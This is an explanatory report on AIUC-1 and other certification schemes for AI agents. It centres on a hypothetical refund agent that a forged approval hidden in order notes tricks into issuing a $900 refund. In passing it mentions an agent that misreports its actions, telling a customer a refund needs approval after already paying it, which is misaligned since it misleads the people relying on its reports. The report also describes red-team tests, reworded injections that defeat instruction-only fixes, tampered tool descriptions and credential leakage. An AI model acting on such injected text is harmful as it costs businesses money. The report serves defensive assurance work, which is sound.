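The company first chooses the agent it wants to certify. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026), who works for the auditor Schellman, advises companies with several agents to start with those that make the most decisions alone, see the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. The scheme is open to organisations that develop or deploy agents, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. A shop could therefore seek a certificate for its own deployment of the refund agent, even if it did not build the agent. HITRUST would not allow this.

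During scoping, the company and the auditor review the agent's architecture, agree on the evidence they will need and note initial gaps. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* says a company doesn't need ISO/IEC 42001 beforehand, though work already done for that standard can count as evidence.

The auditor next gathers policies, contracts, records of approvals and technical material, and the company closes any gaps before testing begins. BSI, the British standards body, calls its share of this work the "Operational Controls Audit" in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. It covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sigman describes AIUC's own team helping the company close the gaps, while Sensiba describes its auditors working alongside the client. In both accounts, an organisation that will later judge the agent helps prepare it, which bears on the certifier's independence.

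AIUC then runs the technical evaluation. According to Limebear, it runs thousands of attacks, modeled on real AI incidents, against the production system to look for hallucinations, prompt injection vulnerabilities, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Applicants fix the weaknesses AIUC finds, so most go through two rounds of fixes, one before the tests and one after.

In the last stage, the auditor judges the documents and test results together against the requirements and writes the report. AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials, and Sensiba and Fin agree. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue it, but AIUC's own account is more reliable on this point. The auditor therefore gives AIUC a verdict to consider, much as an external assessor submits scores to HITRUST.

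A company that passes receives the certificate, a full audit report with the test results and a badge for its website. The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the quarterly tests continue. Fin recommends that buyers ask for the report because, unlike the badge, it identifies the product and the version of the standard.

AIUC itself accredits the auditors. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation.

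### How long it takes

Limebear and Sigman both say the process takes four to eight weeks. Fin found two estimates on AIUC's pages, four to eight weeks on one and five to ten on another, and attributes the difference to how mature a company's safeguards are when it starts. None of the three gives a price.

Companies that build on a certified platform can get certified faster. ElevenLabs says its customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. One customer, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, took four weeks to certify a voice agent that answers enquiries, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. ElevenLabs chose that example to sell its platform, so it probably shows the process at its quickest. The software company with the refund agent would need longer, because it first has to build a payment limit.

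### What AIUC-1 leaves to other certificates

Fin notes that AIUC-1 avoids duplicating general frameworks such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. It covers access to the AI system and the environment the agent runs in, but it doesn't examine the rest of a company's IT the way HITRUST's base assessment does. A shop that received only a software company's AIUC-1 certificate would know little about the security of that company's payroll system or office laptops.

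In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2, announced a joint offering to fill this gap. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first "comprehensive" independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, though HITRUST has tied its AI certificate to a general security assessment since 2024. The AICPA's involvement could still increase adoption considerably, because many large buyers already ask their suppliers for SOC 2.

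### The refund agent under D003

D003 requires safeguards that stop tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate how the controls apply. The software company fails all three of D003's core controls if its only safeguard is a sentence in the model's instructions.

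The first, D003.1, covers authorisation and validation. The agent may call only approved functions, here the order lookup and the refund, and ordinary software checks the details of each call before it runs. For a refund, that software could confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid and that the goods are back in the warehouse. The warehouse check would have blocked the refund for the $900 camera because the customer still had it, regardless of the delivery note's effect on the model.

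AIUC lets the company choose which details to validate. If the software checked only that the order existed and the amount was a number, the $900 refund call would go through. A good auditor would ask why nobody checks refunds against the shop's own refund conditions.

The second core control, D003.2, calls for "rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use". It is one of the few controls without a "for example", so skipping it is harder to justify. The software company would build the $100 limit into the payment function, which would then reject a larger amount even if the model's output indicates that a supervisor approved it. The cap also catches cases that validation misses. If the customer had returned a brick and the warehouse had recorded it as a camera, the cap would still have blocked the $900 payment.

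D003.2 has two weak points. First, it sets no figure, so a company could choose a cap of $1,000 and comply while its agent still issued the camera refund. Second, AIUC's example describes the evidence as "rate or transaction limits", so an auditor might accept a ceiling of 20 refunds an hour with no limit on their size. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the release, which calls for both. It would also be hard to reconcile with the objective AIUC states in the same example, that the agent stay within the transaction limits assigned to its use case, which in the shop's case is $100.

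D003.3 requires the company to track every tool call and watch for attempts to go beyond the agent's scope. The evidence would be a log of each call's function, order number, amount and outcome. The log can't stop a payment, but the company would see from a run of refused $900 requests that someone is probing the agent. Finding out why the model made the request is harder, because a full record of the agent's steps, including results from earlier tool calls, is only a supplemental control under E015. A company that skips that control might know that the agent requested $900 but struggle to trace the request to a delivery note.

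Human approval (D003.4) is supplemental. The company could hold refunds above $100 for staff approval, or it could have the function refuse them and tell customers to contact the shop. Either would protect the money, but refusal doesn't depend on the attention of someone who approves refunds all afternoon. Leaving approval optional is therefore defensible if the cap is low. With a $1,000 cap and no approval step, a certified agent could still pay out $900 because of a forged note.

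### Testing the tool calls under D004

D004 requires outside testers to check the same behaviour. In AIUC's example, they try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. With the refund agent, they might plant a false approval in an order record, pose as one customer and ask for another's address, or press the agent to promise compensation for an injury.

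Testers have to check what the agent's tools did as well as what the agent wrote. An agent might tell a customer that a refund needs approval after it has already sent the money, and a tester who read only the conversation would record a success. AIUC similarly recommends monitoring the sequence and consequences of an agent's actions along with its final outputs.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a finding could develop. The testers create 40 orders worth more than $100, none of them returned, and hide a false approval in each record. D004 itself sets no pass mark, but the company has agreed to an acceptance criterion of zero, meaning that the agent must pay no refund above $100 without real approval.

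| Test | Protection in place | Refund calls by the model | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | The $100 rule in the model's instructions | 6 of 40 | 6 |
| Retest with the same notes | A new instruction to ignore approvals in order records | 0 of 40 | 0 |
| Retest with new wording in the notes | The same new instruction | 2 of 40 | 2 |
| Second retest with the new wording | A $100 cap and a warehouse check in the payment software | 2 of 40 | 0 |

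The company rates the finding from the first test as severe because it involves money, assigns it to the engineer in charge of payments and sets a short deadline. The engineer tries the quickest fix, which is to add another sentence to the agent's instructions. This blocks the notes the testers have already used, but when they reword the notes, two refunds go through. If they had only repeated the original notes, the company would have closed the finding with the weakness still in place.

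The engineer then changes the payment software. Two of the notes still lead the model to call the payment function, but the function rejects both calls and no money leaves the shop. This is a better result than the second row, even though the model performed worse, because the protection no longer depends on predicting what an attacker will write. The auditor can check the protection in both the code and the test results, which links D003 and D004.

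According to AIUC's example, the report should record the acceptance criteria, the findings, the fix and retest, the remaining risk, any conditions on approval and the monitoring threshold. Here, the condition might be that nobody raises the cap without a new test, and the threshold might be three refused refunds from one customer in a day.

Some risk remains with small refunds. Once worn-out shoes are back in the warehouse, the agent can still refund a customer who claims they arrived damaged. With a cap of $100 per refund and a limit of 20 refunds an hour, a shop could lose at most $2,000 an hour this way until someone notices. In AIUC's example, the institution that uses the agent, rather than the assessor or supplier, decides whether it can accept that kind of risk.

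## Which system does a certificate cover, and for how long?

A certificate covers one agent as it was when outsiders examined it. The refund agent's payment cap and warehouse check protect only refunds that go through the function the testers attacked. A second agent from the same software company, or a new way to pay added next month, may lack those protections. A certificate's scope is the agent, versions, tools, data and environment it applies to.

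Suppose the software company sells two agents, one that answers questions about opening hours and one that pays refunds. It gets only the first certified, which has no tools and passes easily, and puts the AIUC-1 badge on its home page. Every statement on the home page is true, but a shop that buys the refund agent because of the badge has learned nothing about how that agent handles refunds.

Public listings can also make it harder to tell which system a certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry documents the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI services. Since July 2026, companies in the registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*. Each entry is for a company, but the certificate concerns the company's agents, so a shop that finds the mark still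 has to ask which agent was certified.

Evaluation reports can have the same problem. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers can learn little from even a technically rigorous evaluation if its results are reported selectively or unclearly. It proposes publishing audit results with a card that sets out six kinds of context.

### Who decides what counts as the agent?

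Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and deployment context the audit covers.

Companies ordinarily choose which of their products to certify. HITRUST lets a company choose which AI platforms to submit, and Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that a company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification defines its own management system and the roles within it. Letting a company exclude part of a product is more worrying. If the company could submit the refund agent with its order lookup but without its payment tool, the testers could not trigger a bad refund, and the report would contain no failed payment tests.

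AIUC has partly answered this. By July 2026 it had published guidance on scoping the audit, and it told the Financial Stability Board that scoping depends on an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an outside summary, the January 2026 release had already added a scoping questionnaire based on capabilities. Once a company has declared that its agent can pay refunds, it can't decide for itself that the requirements on tool calls don't apply. But it still chooses which agent to submit for audit. Schellman advises starting with the riskiest agents as good practice, but a company can start with its safest agent without breaking any requirement.

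The definitions AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board go further. They distinguish the agent from the "agentic system" around it, which can include the model, its instructions, the data it retrieves, its tools, its permissions and the people who oversee it. They also define an "operating envelope" as the tasks, users, tools, actions, limits and approval rules authorised for the system. For the refund agent, the envelope would be refunds to the original card, for returned goods, up to $100. Under these definitions, an audit that left out the payment tool would be clearly incomplete, because the tool is part of the system.

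But AIUC wrote these definitions for the board's glossary, and the requirements and controls in AIUC-1's July release define neither term. Zeltser's objection is weaker than it was, but it still holds for the text that auditors apply. He advises buyers to be wary of a scope described only as "the agent", because it usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

A useful AIUC-1 scope statement might read "Refund agent, release 3.2, with the order-lookup and card-refund tools, on the shared hosting platform", followed by the exact model version. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the same company might instead cover "the development and operation of AI customer-service software at the Leeds office". Both are precise, but only the AIUC-1 statement would help a shop notice that it is running release 3.4 rather than the certified 3.2.

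ISO's system also has explicit rules about who may change a certificate's scope after it is issued. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, assigns the certification body all decisions on expanding or reducing the scope, and on renewing, suspending and restoring the certificate. A company that opens a second office therefore can't add it to the certificate on its own.

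### The vendor's certificate and the shop's deployment

Even a well-drawn scope may not cover the agent as a customer sets it up. Suppose the software company has the agent certified with a $100 refund cap. A camera shop finds that most of its refunds need staff approval, so it raises the cap to $1,000 in its own settings. It also connects an old order database in which customers, couriers and staff all write in the same notes field. The software company's certificate is still valid, but the shop now runs the agent in a configuration that nobody has tested.

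AIUC accepts that neither a provider's certificate nor an assessment of the underlying model can show whether a customer's deployment is properly controlled. It recommended to the Financial Stability Board that authorities and industry press providers for consistent disclosures, notice of changes and assurance that many customers can share. Each institution would assess its own configuration, record what it couldn't find out and remain accountable for the outcome.

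AIUC also separates certification from what it calls deployment-specific assurance, an assessment of whether the controls suit a particular use and, where relevant, whether they work there. AIUC says neither guarantees safety. A shop can also seek AIUC-1, so the distinction depends partly on who applies. If the camera shop had its own deployment certified, the $1,000 cap and the old database would be in scope.

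The property site Immobiliare.it did this for the voice agent it built on ElevenLabs' certified platform. According to Limebear's figures, a customer building on a certified platform must still meet at least a quarter of the requirements itself.

A small camera shop probably won't pay for a certificate, but it can still run the most important check itself. An employee could place a test order for $1,200, write a false approval in the notes and ask the agent for a refund without returning anything. A single refusal would prove little, but if the agent issues the refund, the shop knows not to deploy it, whatever certificate the vendor holds.

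### How long the schemes wait before looking again

The alternatives to AIUC-1's yearly certificate and quarterly tests run for longer or involve fewer outside checks.

| | Certificate lasts | Outsiders return | Recent revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | 12 months | Tests at least quarterly, full audit yearly | Every quarter |
| HITRUST ai1 | One year | At the next assessment | Version 11.8.0 of the underlying catalogue in May 2026, soon after 11.7 |
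| HITRUST ai2 | Two years | Interim assessment by the first anniversary | As for ai1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years | Surveillance audit each year | None since the 2023 edition |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with the first surveillance audit typically 9 to 12 months after certification and the second after 21 to 24 months, according to startiso.pages.dev's *Maintaining Compliance*. That schedule is reasonable for checking whether managers still hold their reviews, but slow for an agent whose model may change several times a year.

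The quarterly tests are AIUC-1's clearest advantage here, but they don't recheck everything it certifies. Limebear describes an annual re-audit of the technical and legal controls, with only the technical tests repeated in between. If the software company stopped reviewing its payment logs in April, it could still pass a technical test in June, and the auditor might not find out until the following year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

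According to Fin, the certificate stays valid only if the quarterly tests take place, but the requirements don't state how bad a result would have to be for AIUC to suspend the certificate. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results as well as the date.

### What changed in AIUC-1 during 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and the releases have followed the spread of agents into new kinds of work.

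The **January** release focused on voice agents. Callers can't see an on-screen label, so one control in the current text calls for disclosure during voice interactions, such as an announcement at the start of the call that the speaker is an AI. ai-era.pages.dev counts 26 changed requirements, equal to about half of the 51 now active. The two retired requirements were also withdrawn in the first quarter. One, which called for documented approval of system changes, is now part of E004, on accountability. The other, on sharing transparency reports, moved into E017, which is optional. A policy for sharing such documents with outsiders is now a supplemental control there, so a certified company need not have one.

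The **April** changes covered connections over MCP and between agents. When an agent calls a tool on an MCP server, an impostor could pose as the shop's order system and send back false records, or pose as the agent and request refunds. B008 now requires authentication on these connections and protection of the data that passes over them. For links between agents, it gives the example of mutual authentication, in which each agent proves its identity to the other. A tool can also change after a company has approved it. Models read a tool's description to decide how to use it, so an attacker who rewrites the description can steer the model without changing the model's own instructions. Monitoring for such changes is supplemental under B006.

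The **July** update addressed generated code and leaked credentials. A coding agent may recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. B010 suggests checking that a package exists before the agent uses it, and avoiding packages whose names imitate well-known ones. This matters little for the refund agent, which writes no code.

A008, on credentials, matters more to the software company, which holds a key that authorises payments. If the key is in the text the model reads, a prompt injection might get the model to print it, and the attacker could then pay himself without using the agent. The requirement calls for secure storage of credentials that users provide to connect services. One of its examples is to fetch a credential only when a tool needs it, so that it doesn't stay in the model's context. The $100 cap wouldn't limit payments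 made with a stolen key if the key works directly with the payment service and only the company's own software enforces the cap.

The next quarterly release was due in October. A certificate's date is therefore a poor guide to which requirements it covers. A company certified in February 2026 could have passed without an auditor asking about the credential controls that AIUC added in July, and its next full audit would be in February 2027. AIUC may test against new threats in the meantime, according to Limebear, but a new test doesn't show that the company has adopted every new control. Two vendors with valid certificates may have met noticeably different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which release of the standard each certificate covers.

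ISO updates its standards far more slowly, reviewing each at least every five years, and it published ISO/IEC 42001 eleven months before Anthropic released MCP. The delay does less harm to ISO/IEC 42001 than it would to AIUC-1, because a requirement that companies assess their risks covers MCP without naming it. HITRUST's catalogue names particular threats, so it goes out of date faster, but its 2026 revisions appear to have added little for agents. Quarterly revision suits a standard like AIUC-1 that tells companies what technical safeguards to build, though it makes certificates harder to compare.

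### A new model and a new payment tool

Suppose AIUC certifies the refund agent on 1 March. On 1 May, the software company switches to a newer model and adds a tool that refunds by bank transfer, for customers whose cards have expired. The $100 cap and the warehouse check are in the card-refund function, and the engineer who writes the transfer tool forgets to copy them. This recreates the original weakness while the certificate is still valid.

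AIUC-1 requires formal approval to switch to the new model (E004), and that triggers the company's own pre-release testing (C002). A careful team would rerun its false-approval orders against the new model. But if it ran them through the card-refund function, the cap would reject the payments, and the results would look excellent even if the model had followed the orders.

The rules are less clear about the new tool because E004's list does not mention it. The company would probably have to change the user's workflow, since customers must now enter bank details. It might also materially change the model's instructions to explain when to use transfers. Either change would trigger E004 and C002, but a company in a hurry could argue that a transfer is just another way of paying the same refund. D003 applies in any case, so the missing cap would put the company in breach from the first day, and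 no outsider is due to check its compliance.

The July requirements and controls do not oblige a company to tell AIUC or the auditor about either change, or to bring the next test forward, though its certification contract could. Without such a term, the next quarterly test would be due around the start of June, about a month after the change, and the next full audit the following March. The testers would find the problem in June only if they knew about the transfer tool and included it in the test.

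In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed a much longer list of changes that should lead an institution to reassess an agent. The table compares that advice with AIUC-1's internal approval and testing rules.

| Change | Do E004 and C002 require approval and internal testing? | Does AIUC recommend reassessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The company selects a newer model | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier updates the model under the same name | Only if the company counts the effect as material | Yes |
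| The company adds a payment tool | Not by name; yes if it changes the user's workflow or materially changes the instructions | Yes |
| The company raises the cap from $100 to $1,000 | Unclear, since E004 mentions adding or removing guardrails | Yes |
| The agent starts serving shops in another country | Not by name | Yes |
| Researchers discover a new kind of attack | No, because the system itself hasn't changed | Yes |

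Even a company that uses E004's suggested threshold of a 10% movement in performance can easily miss the supplier's silent update. For example, it might run 540 tests, 500 with ordinary customer questions and 40 with false approvals. Before the update, the model handles all of them correctly. Afterwards, it still answers the ordinary questions but requests a payment in four of the false-approval tests. The overall score drops by only 0.7 percentage points, far below the threshold, although one in ten of the attacks now gets past the model. A separate limit for payment tests would work better, and AIUC-1 allows one because the 10% figure is only an example.

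AIUC advises institutions to work out which risks, controls, tests and approvals a change affects, and to reassess only those if they can show that the rest of the system is untouched. For the transfer tool, that would mean reassessing the tool-call requirements, the list of services the agent may reach, and the protection of bank details and payment credentials, while the tests for medical advice could wait. If a change takes the system outside its approved envelope, AIUC wants the institution to revisit its decision before using the new function. If the envelope covered only card refunds, for example, the shop couldn't switch on bank transfers until somebody had checked them.

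These recommendations are about how banks should manage their agents and do not bind holders of an AIUC-1 certificate. HITRUST's change control comes closer on one point because it explicitly covers a language model's tools. But the company again manages the changes itself, and under ai1 an outside assessor may not see the records until the next assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to plan its changes, and a surveillance auditor might check that planning months later.

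A shop considering the refund agent in May should therefore ask the vendor:

- Which release of the agent, model version, tools and data did the audit cover, and which will we be using?
- Which release of AIUC-1 did the auditor apply?
- When was the last quarterly test, did it include bank transfers, and which findings are still open?
- What has changed since that test, who approved it, and what did your own tests find?
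- Which limits can we alter ourselves, and which combinations has anyone tested?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, add a tool or raise a limit?

The vendor's promise to give advance notice belongs in the purchase contract, because AIUC-1 doesn't require the vendor to tell the shop that the agent can now send bank transfers.

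## What other private schemes certify AI products?

Several other private bodies certify AI, but judging by their own descriptions, none requires outsiders to attack an agent as a condition of certification, unlike AIUC. Most examine documents. The few that test AI systems either exclude agents or don't test whether an agent can be tricked. The software company could therefore get two or three of these certificates for its refund agent without anyone discovering that the agent has no payment limit.

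### The Cloud Security Alliance's registry

STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's programme for AI services, has two levels. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire on how its service implements the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of AI security controls. It can also have software score the answers, which earns a "Valid-AI-ted" badge. Neither version involves a third-party audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, although the same page lists a "Level 1 certification" among the benefits of automated scoring. In ISO's vocabulary, the automated version is closer to a supplier's declaration than to a certification, because the software evaluates the company's answers and not the service itself.

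The Cloud Security Alliance charges $595 for up to ten scoring attempts, with detailed feedback, on its older cloud security questionnaire, according to its *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*. The feedback helps a company that forgot to describe a control, but it could also help a company with weak controls describe them better.

Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI involves an outside auditor. When the Alliance launched it in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the completed AI questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The auditor examined the company's management system, but the company itself answered the questions about AI security. Microsoft was among the first holders (Om_Vaiti, 2025, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*).

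Companies can now also reach Level 2 by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report to cover AI. On the ISO routes, the auditor rather than the company has to submit the result to the registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026).

The Controls Matrix has 18 domains, and its opening controls require audit policies, independent assessments at least once a year and plans to correct what auditors find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends that these assessments include adversarial testing "where applicable". The software company would struggle to argue that such testing doesn't apply to an agent that pays out money. But this is only guidance. The control itself requires only assessments "according to relevant standards", so a buyer can't tell from a Level 2 listing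 whether anyone ran adversarial tests on the product.

The AIUC-1 trustmark that some companies can add to their entries does show buyers that someone attacked an agent. But it is not a third STAR level, and the announcement by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) doesn't require a Level 2 listing. A company could therefore display a self-completed questionnaire next to a mark that depends on quarterly attacks. The Alliance also contributed to AIUC-1, so its decision to display the mark is not an independent endorsement.

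### A certificate for publishers

The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), which audits publishers' audience figures, has offered an ethical AI certification since April 2025. It certifies the publisher, not any AI system. AAM made the certification part of membership for all publishers in April 2026 (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026). The British media auditor ABC joined as a partner on 29 October, according to ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*.

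The *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide*, from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), sets out eight areas, including human oversight, bias, privacy and staff training. A publisher completes a checklist and sends supporting documents, which AAM reviews. AAM tells the publisher about any gaps, advises on closing them and publicly names only the companies that pass.

AAM's most detailed requirements cover disclosure to readers. A publisher must label text that AI generated entirely from prompts with little human editing, but needn't label an article just because a reporter used AI for research. AAM samples published content to check the labels, rather than relying on the publisher's policy alone. If a newspaper used the refund agent for cancelled subscriptions, AAM would ask who oversees it and what happens if a supplier's high-risk system fails, but its process doesn't include testing the agent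 with a forged approval.

### Marks for AI products

UL Solutions, an American company best known for testing electrical goods, certifies AI products against UL 3115, a set of requirements published in October 2025. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, under what it called an AI safety testing service. One covers an "optimization agent" from the energy company Qcells. The agent forecasts a data centre's energy supply and demand, coordinates on-site equipment and advises the operators, who stay in control. The other covers Omniconn's platform for running buildings, which includes automated controls.

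Two months later, UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company was delivering these services "entirely through document review". He also said later in the interview that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions. The first statement deserves more weight because it is more specific and describes the service in its current form. UL has thus certified a product its maker calls an agent, probably without trying to make it fail. Slone also said the certificate covers only one version and one use case at a particular point in time.

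TÜV AUSTRIA, one of several inspection companies with the TÜV name, issues a Trusted AI certificate. Its auditors read the documentation and interview staff, then inspect the machine-learning components and their protection against manipulation. The certificate covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. TÜV AUSTRIA chose these models because their tasks are clearly defined and they allow formal validation.

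That choice helps explain why so few bodies test agents. An inspector can test a model that spots defective machine parts by showing it a thousand photographs of parts whose condition is known and counting the mistakes. The refund agent is harder to test because the right action depends on the order, the shop's rules and what the customer wrote in the notes. The tester also has to build a working shop around the agent to see whether money moves.

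TÜV SÜD, a separate company, sells a voluntary certificate that an AI product meets "some or all" of the EU AI Act's general technical requirements. A certificate may cover only some of them, so buyers need to ask which. The certificate helps a manufacturer prepare for the Act's legal procedure, but doesn't replace it or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE mark. The testing company Nemko has a similar mark for AI products, and Nemko Digital says the mark's criteria for high-risk systems align with the Act.

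The engineers' association IEEE certifies AI products on ethics. Assessors authorised by IEEE evaluate a product's transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. TÜV SÜD issued an IEEE certificate to the Austrian logistics startup Digicust. The refund agent could do well on most of these criteria by telling customers it is an AI, treating them alike and keeping their addresses private. The accountability criterion includes human oversight, so a careful assessor might ask who can stop a large refund, but the steps IEEE lists don't include a test attack on the product. IEEE also licenses individual assessors to award an "Assessed by" logo, which isn't full certification, though IEEE presents it as a path towards it.

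South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) uses the name CAT for certificates that cover different things. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) reports that a language model from the telecoms company KT received one in July 2026. DigitalToday reports that the government of Gyeonggi province received one earlier that year for the way it governs AI.

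Yun also reports that KT's model completed about 87% of the tasks in a benchmark that involves working with connected systems. This benchmark is closer to an agent's work than a language test is, but it measures whether the model can complete tasks, and a model that scores well may still act on a false approval in a delivery note.

TTA has also certified an agent, Hancom Assistant, which drafts reports and edits documents. The certificate is for usability, and Hwang lists ease of learning, convenience and response to errors among its 20 criteria.

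### The certificates compared

| Certificate and owner | What it covers | Do outsiders test behaviour? | Who assesses | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (AIUC) | An agent | Yes, with attacks at least quarterly | AIUC and the audit firms it accredits | 12 months |
| ai1 and ai2 (HITRUST) | An AI system in use | Not required; the company arranges security tests | Assessors accredited by HITRUST | One or two years |
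| STAR for AI Level 1 (Cloud Security Alliance) | An AI service, as its provider describes it | No | The provider, with optional automated scoring | Yearly updates for ordinary STAR self-assessments |
| STAR for AI Level 2 (Cloud Security Alliance) | A management system or controls, extended to AI | Recommended where applicable | A certification body or accounting firm | In ordinary STAR, three years through ISO/IEC 27001 or one through SOC 2 |
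| Ethical AI Certification (AAM) | A publisher | No, but AAM samples content for labels | AAM | Annual review |
| UL 3115 (UL Solutions) | One version and use of an AI product | No, as of May 2026 | UL Solutions | Depends on surveillance and recertification |
| Trusted AI (TÜV AUSTRIA) | A supervised-learning application | Technical inspection, but not for agents | TÜV AUSTRIA | Three years, with annual monitoring |
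| AI Act conformity certificate (TÜV SÜD) | An AI product and its documentation | Mainly a review of documentation and conformity | TÜV SÜD | No fixed term announced |
| CertifAIEd (IEEE) | An AI product | Not among the listed steps | Assessors authorised by IEEE | No term in IEEE's overview |
| CAT (TTA) | An AI model or an organisation's governance | Evaluates trustworthiness, not attacks on an agent's tools | TTA | KT had successive models certified separately |

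AIUC-1 is the only certificate in the table that covers agents and requires attacks by outside testers, repeated on a fixed schedule. It no longer relies on a single audit firm, and Sensiba names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind among the others. AIUC's testers still carry out the attacks, so one company does nearly all the behavioural testing behind agent certificates.

### Ratings that would test agents

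More testing may come from ratings, which give a product a score or level instead of a certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance launched a rating called RiskRubric in September 2025. It combines automated red-teaming with public information to give AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes the Alliance's plan to extend RiskRubric to agents and MCP servers in the third quarter of 2026. The plan calls for testing agents on whole tasks and testing MCP servers for qualities such as resistance to abusive tool calls. Scanning tools from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk would produce the first scores, with a confidence index showing how many scanners contributed. An operator may score its own products if it discloses this.

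The new version replaces a measure of the vendor's reputation with "Excessive Agency", which measures whether a system stays within its limits. It counts for 16% of the score before any adjustment for the type of product. An agent that scores 90 on the other five measures and 20 on this one would get 78.8 overall, so a shop considering letting it pay refunds should look at the separate scores.

MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, has taken up almost exactly the refund agent's case. In 2025, it asked experts what evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, according to MLCommons (2025). The resulting prototype, by McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, rates an agent on a specific task and tests harder qualities only after it has met the basic ones:

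- R0: research results suggest that the agent may be able to do the task.
- R1: it does the task correctly in usual circumstances.
- R2: it stays within its intended tasks.
- R3: it protects confidential data, remains under the user's control and copes with unusual situations.
- R4: it resists attackers.
- R5: it behaves predictably and helpfully.

At R3, an agent has to get explicit consent before an action with significant or irreversible consequences, which could include a $900 refund. R4 deals with attackers who trick the agent, such as the paper's example of one who gets an agent to sell a product below cost. A shop that saw an R3 rating would know that the agent had not yet been shown to resist such attackers, which is more than it could learn from most of the certificates above.

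The ladder's benchmarks use a standard version of each task, so they can't show how an agent behaves with one shop's old order database. McGregor and colleagues therefore treat them as a way to choose which agents to put through the buyer's own acceptance tests. The prototype's first real results, which include retail order management, provide evidence only for R0.

MLCommons has also announced a programme that will offer official benchmark tests and a risk label that non-specialists can read. MLCommons (2026) intends the programme to supply the measurements that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves unspecified. The announcement doesn't promise a certificate for agents.

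### Public work on agent standards

Public bodies are working on some of the same problems. In the United States, NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but it doesn't currently certify vendors' agents under it. As part of its wider work on measurement, NIST has asked engineers and compliance officers where current evaluations of agents fall short, and in April 2026 it held a webinar on building measurement tools into the systems agents work in. Better measurements could eventually give private certifiers common tests.

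The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' digital agency, launched a focus group on AI agents on 9 July 2026. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group will develop frameworks for keeping agents identifiable, accountable and under human control. The ITU is concerned about agents that impersonate people or make decisions nobody authorised, as the refund agent did on a small scale with its $900 payment. The ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before it has a formal standard, so auditors do not yet have an ITU standard to certify agents against.

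## Which agent failures do the requirements cover?

AIUC-1 covers failures that end in a forbidden tool call better than HITRUST's assessment or ISO/IEC 42001 does. It does much less about failures that develop over several conversations or pass through several agents, and about agents that misreport what they did. AIUC evidently knows about most of these gaps, because its advice to the Financial Stability Board calls for protections that its own standard omits or makes optional.

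The same bad refund can have different causes. A forged delivery note can fool the model, but the model can also misread the refund rule without any attack, or call a tool that an attacker has altered. AIUC suggested that financial firms record the source of each incident separately from the type of failure. This distinction also helps in comparing standards, because an input filter can help only against the forged note, while a $100 cap in the payment function limits the loss whatever the cause.

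The table compares only HITRUST and AIUC-1, because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each company to identify its own risks and so treats all the failures in this section alike. A company can miss some of the listed HITRUST requirements and still be certified, but AIUC-1's core controls are mandatory wherever they apply.

| Failure | Closest HITRUST requirements | AIUC-1 core controls | AIUC-1 supplemental controls |
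|---|---|---|---|
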